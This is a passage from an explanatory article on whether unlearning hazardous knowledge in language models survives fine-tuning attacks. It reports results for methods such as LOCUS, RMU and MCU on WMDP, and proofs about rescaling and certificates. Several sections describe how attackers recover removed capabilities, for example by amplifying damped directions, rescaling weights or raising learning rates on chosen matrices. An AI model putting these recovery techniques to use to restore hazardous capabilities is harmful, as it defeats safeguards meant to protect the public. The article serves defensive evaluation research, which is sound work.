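Average accuracy on WMDP's three subjects fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general ability. Gradient ascent across the whole network lowered accuracy about as much but preserved only 87.4% of general ability. Either changing 1% of the parameters or suppressing eight directions produced most of the forgetting.

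Although the LOCUS edit is small, an attacker can't undo it by ablation as they can with RMU, because RMU adds a removable vector while LOCUS reduces a matrix's response along certain directions. A weak edit could still be reversed. With λ at 0.9, the matrix keeps a tenth of its response along each direction, so an attacker who found the directions could multiply that response by ten. With λ at 1, the matrix has no response left to amplify, but the activations still carry the signal and other matrices may still respond to it. Das and Roy report that LOCUS slowed recovery under steering and two kinds of fine-tuning, but that strong enough training partly restored the capability. Even before any attack, accuracy was 38.9%, well above guessing, which means much of the knowledge was still accessible.

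### Changes in the minor components

Another possible sign is the directions along which unlearning changes a model's activations. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and principal component analysis ranks directions by this variation. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on text to be forgotten. Unlearning mostly changed activations along the few dominant directions. Retraining the model on part of the forgotten material often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less of the change along minor ones.

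They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the share of the change reversed after T steps along a direction with variance σ² is approximately

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where c is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, then by the time training has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the minor one. They also argue that even unlimited training may not restore the minor directions, because the gradients from different examples tend to cancel there.

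Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be at right angles to the originals. They also combined it with an older technique, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes dominant components from the gradient before each update. To attack each model, they retrained it on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the remaining 20%. These are the results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%.

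| Unlearning method | Before the attack | After the attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

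Adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions after the attack only from 49.8% to 48.7%. MCU makes a large difference only when added to CIR. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a possible reason: MCU constrains the loss, but the resulting weight changes can still extend into the dominant directions. CIR limits the weight changes themselves. With the best combination, the attack recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy, and the defence barely lowered the model's MMLU score. This result supports the idea that the location of the change matters.

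The explanation also suggests how to attack the defence. According to the formula, minor directions are hard to change because training moves slowly along them. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues suspected that RepNoise and NPO similarly put the changes an attacker needs where the loss is nearly flat. An optimiser that takes longer steps in flat directions, or a rescaling that makes those directions steeper, would be a more demanding test of MCU than standard fine-tuning.

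### Slow recovery at every learning rate

The sweep showed why recovery has to be slow at more than one learning rate before it counts as evidence of durability. An experiment in the October paper shows how wide the range of learning rates may need to be. Rosati and colleagues attached a small trainable layer to a frozen language model with 160 million parameters, with a fixed matrix, multiplied by a scale s, in front of the layer. They set the layer's weights to zero, so its output was the same for every input and s had no effect on what the model produced. They then trained the layer to sort news articles into four topics.

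At a fixed learning rate, the model passed 70% accuracy after one step when s was 1 and after 306 steps when s was 0.02. When s was 0.015, it had not reached 70% after 500 steps. An evaluator who tried only that learning rate would have ranked the model with the smallest s as the most durable. But multiplying the rate by 1/s², which is 2,500 when s is 0.02, restores the original speed exactly.

The February sweep covered only a thirtyfold range of learning rates. A defence that shrinks the relevant gradients by a large factor could survive such a sweep and still be broken in one step at a rate nobody tried. Very high rates usually ruin a real model because they apply to all its parameters, but an attacker can choose to raise the rate for only a few matrices.

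### Recovery like that of a model that never learned

The sign closest to Google DeepMind's standard is a recovery curve that matches that of a model that never learned the material. Such a model is easy to obtain when the forgotten facts are invented, as in Song and colleagues' tests. For knowledge from pretraining, someone has to train a second model on filtered data. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained this way, so they can serve as a comparison as well as a defence.

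Rosati and colleagues made this comparison with BERT-Tiny, a language model with two layers. They taught it to tell world news from business news, then trained its activations on those topics to resemble its activations on other topics. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A linear probe recovered less information about the topic from the model's last layer than from that of a randomly initialised network.

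| Model | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, then taught and scrubbed | 252 |
| Pretrained, never taught the two topics | 75 |
| Randomly initialised | more than 1,000 |

By these figures, the scrubbed model more than meets the standard, because retraining it took over three times as long as teaching a model that had never seen the task. But when the researchers rescaled its query and key weights by a factor of 32, recovery took 25 steps instead of 280 in the one run they tested, a third of the time the untaught model needed. The comparison is still unfair to the scrubbed model, since they didn't try to speed up the untaught one, which was also much worse at the topics they had kept. Even so, it shows that the standard has to compare the fastest attack on each model, rather than the same attack on both.

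Distillation is another way to produce a model that never learned the material. A developer trains a new model to copy the unlearned model's outputs, then releases the new model instead. Its weights never contained the hidden knowledge, so they should hold only what the outputs reveal. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for this. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that reached conclusions similar to theirs, but note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks ran for at most 500 steps. Distillation requires training a second model, but a developer can still use it after discovering a hazard too late to filter the data.

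### Why removing the information is not enough

All these signs are indirect evidence that the information has gone. A direct measure is mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. Xiao and colleagues write that ideal unlearning would bring the mutual information between a model's weights and the forgotten data close to zero. The October paper proves that even zero mutual information would not guarantee slow recovery.

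The proof covers two versions of the measure. One is the information that the weights contain about the particular hazardous dataset the developer left out. The other is the information that the model's internal representation contains about the correct answers. In the construction, the input x is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer y is equal to x. The model computes

z = a·x

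and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output z is then always zero, so it reveals nothing about y. Suppose the developer also trained the rest of the model only on safe data and never touched a. The weights then reveal nothing about the hazardous dataset either, and both measures are exactly zero.

Now an attacker fine-tunes the parameter a on correct answers. The squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model answers every question correctly. The rest of the model, which computes the answers, hasn't changed.

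A second parameter makes the point more sharply. Let the model compute z = a·b·x. If a = 0 and b = 1, one step restores the capability as before. If both are zero, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. The two models give identical outputs and contain identical information, yet one recovers at once and the other never does under this attack. (An attacker who simply set b to 1 by hand would get past the second one.)

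This construction refutes only the general claim that absent information means slow recovery. It doesn't show that filtering or unlearning is useless in practice, because the models are trivial and the input already contains the answer. It does show that a model can meet Google DeepMind's standard perfectly and offer no protection if the capability is easy to create. The released model never had the capability, so restoring it takes exactly as many steps as creating it, which is one. For hazardous biology, the protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard the subject is to teach and how hard the training material is to get.

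### What a certificate would need

A certificate of durability would be a proven minimum number of steps for any attack in a stated class. Rosati and colleagues first show how rescaling limits such guarantees. Rescaling doesn't change what a model computes, so any measure based only on its outputs or information is the same for every rescaled version. A guarantee based on that measure must therefore hold for all of them:

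guaranteed steps ≤ fewest steps needed by any equivalent version of the model

The guarantee could still be useful only if every equivalent version is slow to train. Fragmentation scores and probe results have the same limitation when they depend only on activations that the rescaling doesn't change.

A certificate would also have to describe how the model responds to training. The relevant quantity is the tangent kernel, which measures how much a small change to the weights, made to correct one answer, changes the others. If the kernel is strong in the direction the attacker needs, recovery is fast. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the loss shrinks at least by a constant factor each step:

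loss after t steps ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ × starting loss

Here η is the learning rate, μ combines the strength of the kernel with the shape of the loss, and the lowest possible loss is zero. If ημ is 0.1, the attacker needs at most 22 steps to cut the loss to a tenth of its starting value.

This is a guarantee for the attacker. A defender needs the opposite inequality, which would limit how fast the loss can fall. To prove it, the defender would have to bound the kernel throughout training, because the kernel changes as the model learns and a measurement at release doesn't bound its later values. The proof would also need limits on the attacker's step size and on the effects that the kernel's linear approximation leaves out. It would have to cover any rescaling the attacker can do beforehand and state how much work that takes. The paper doesn't provide such a proof for any language model.
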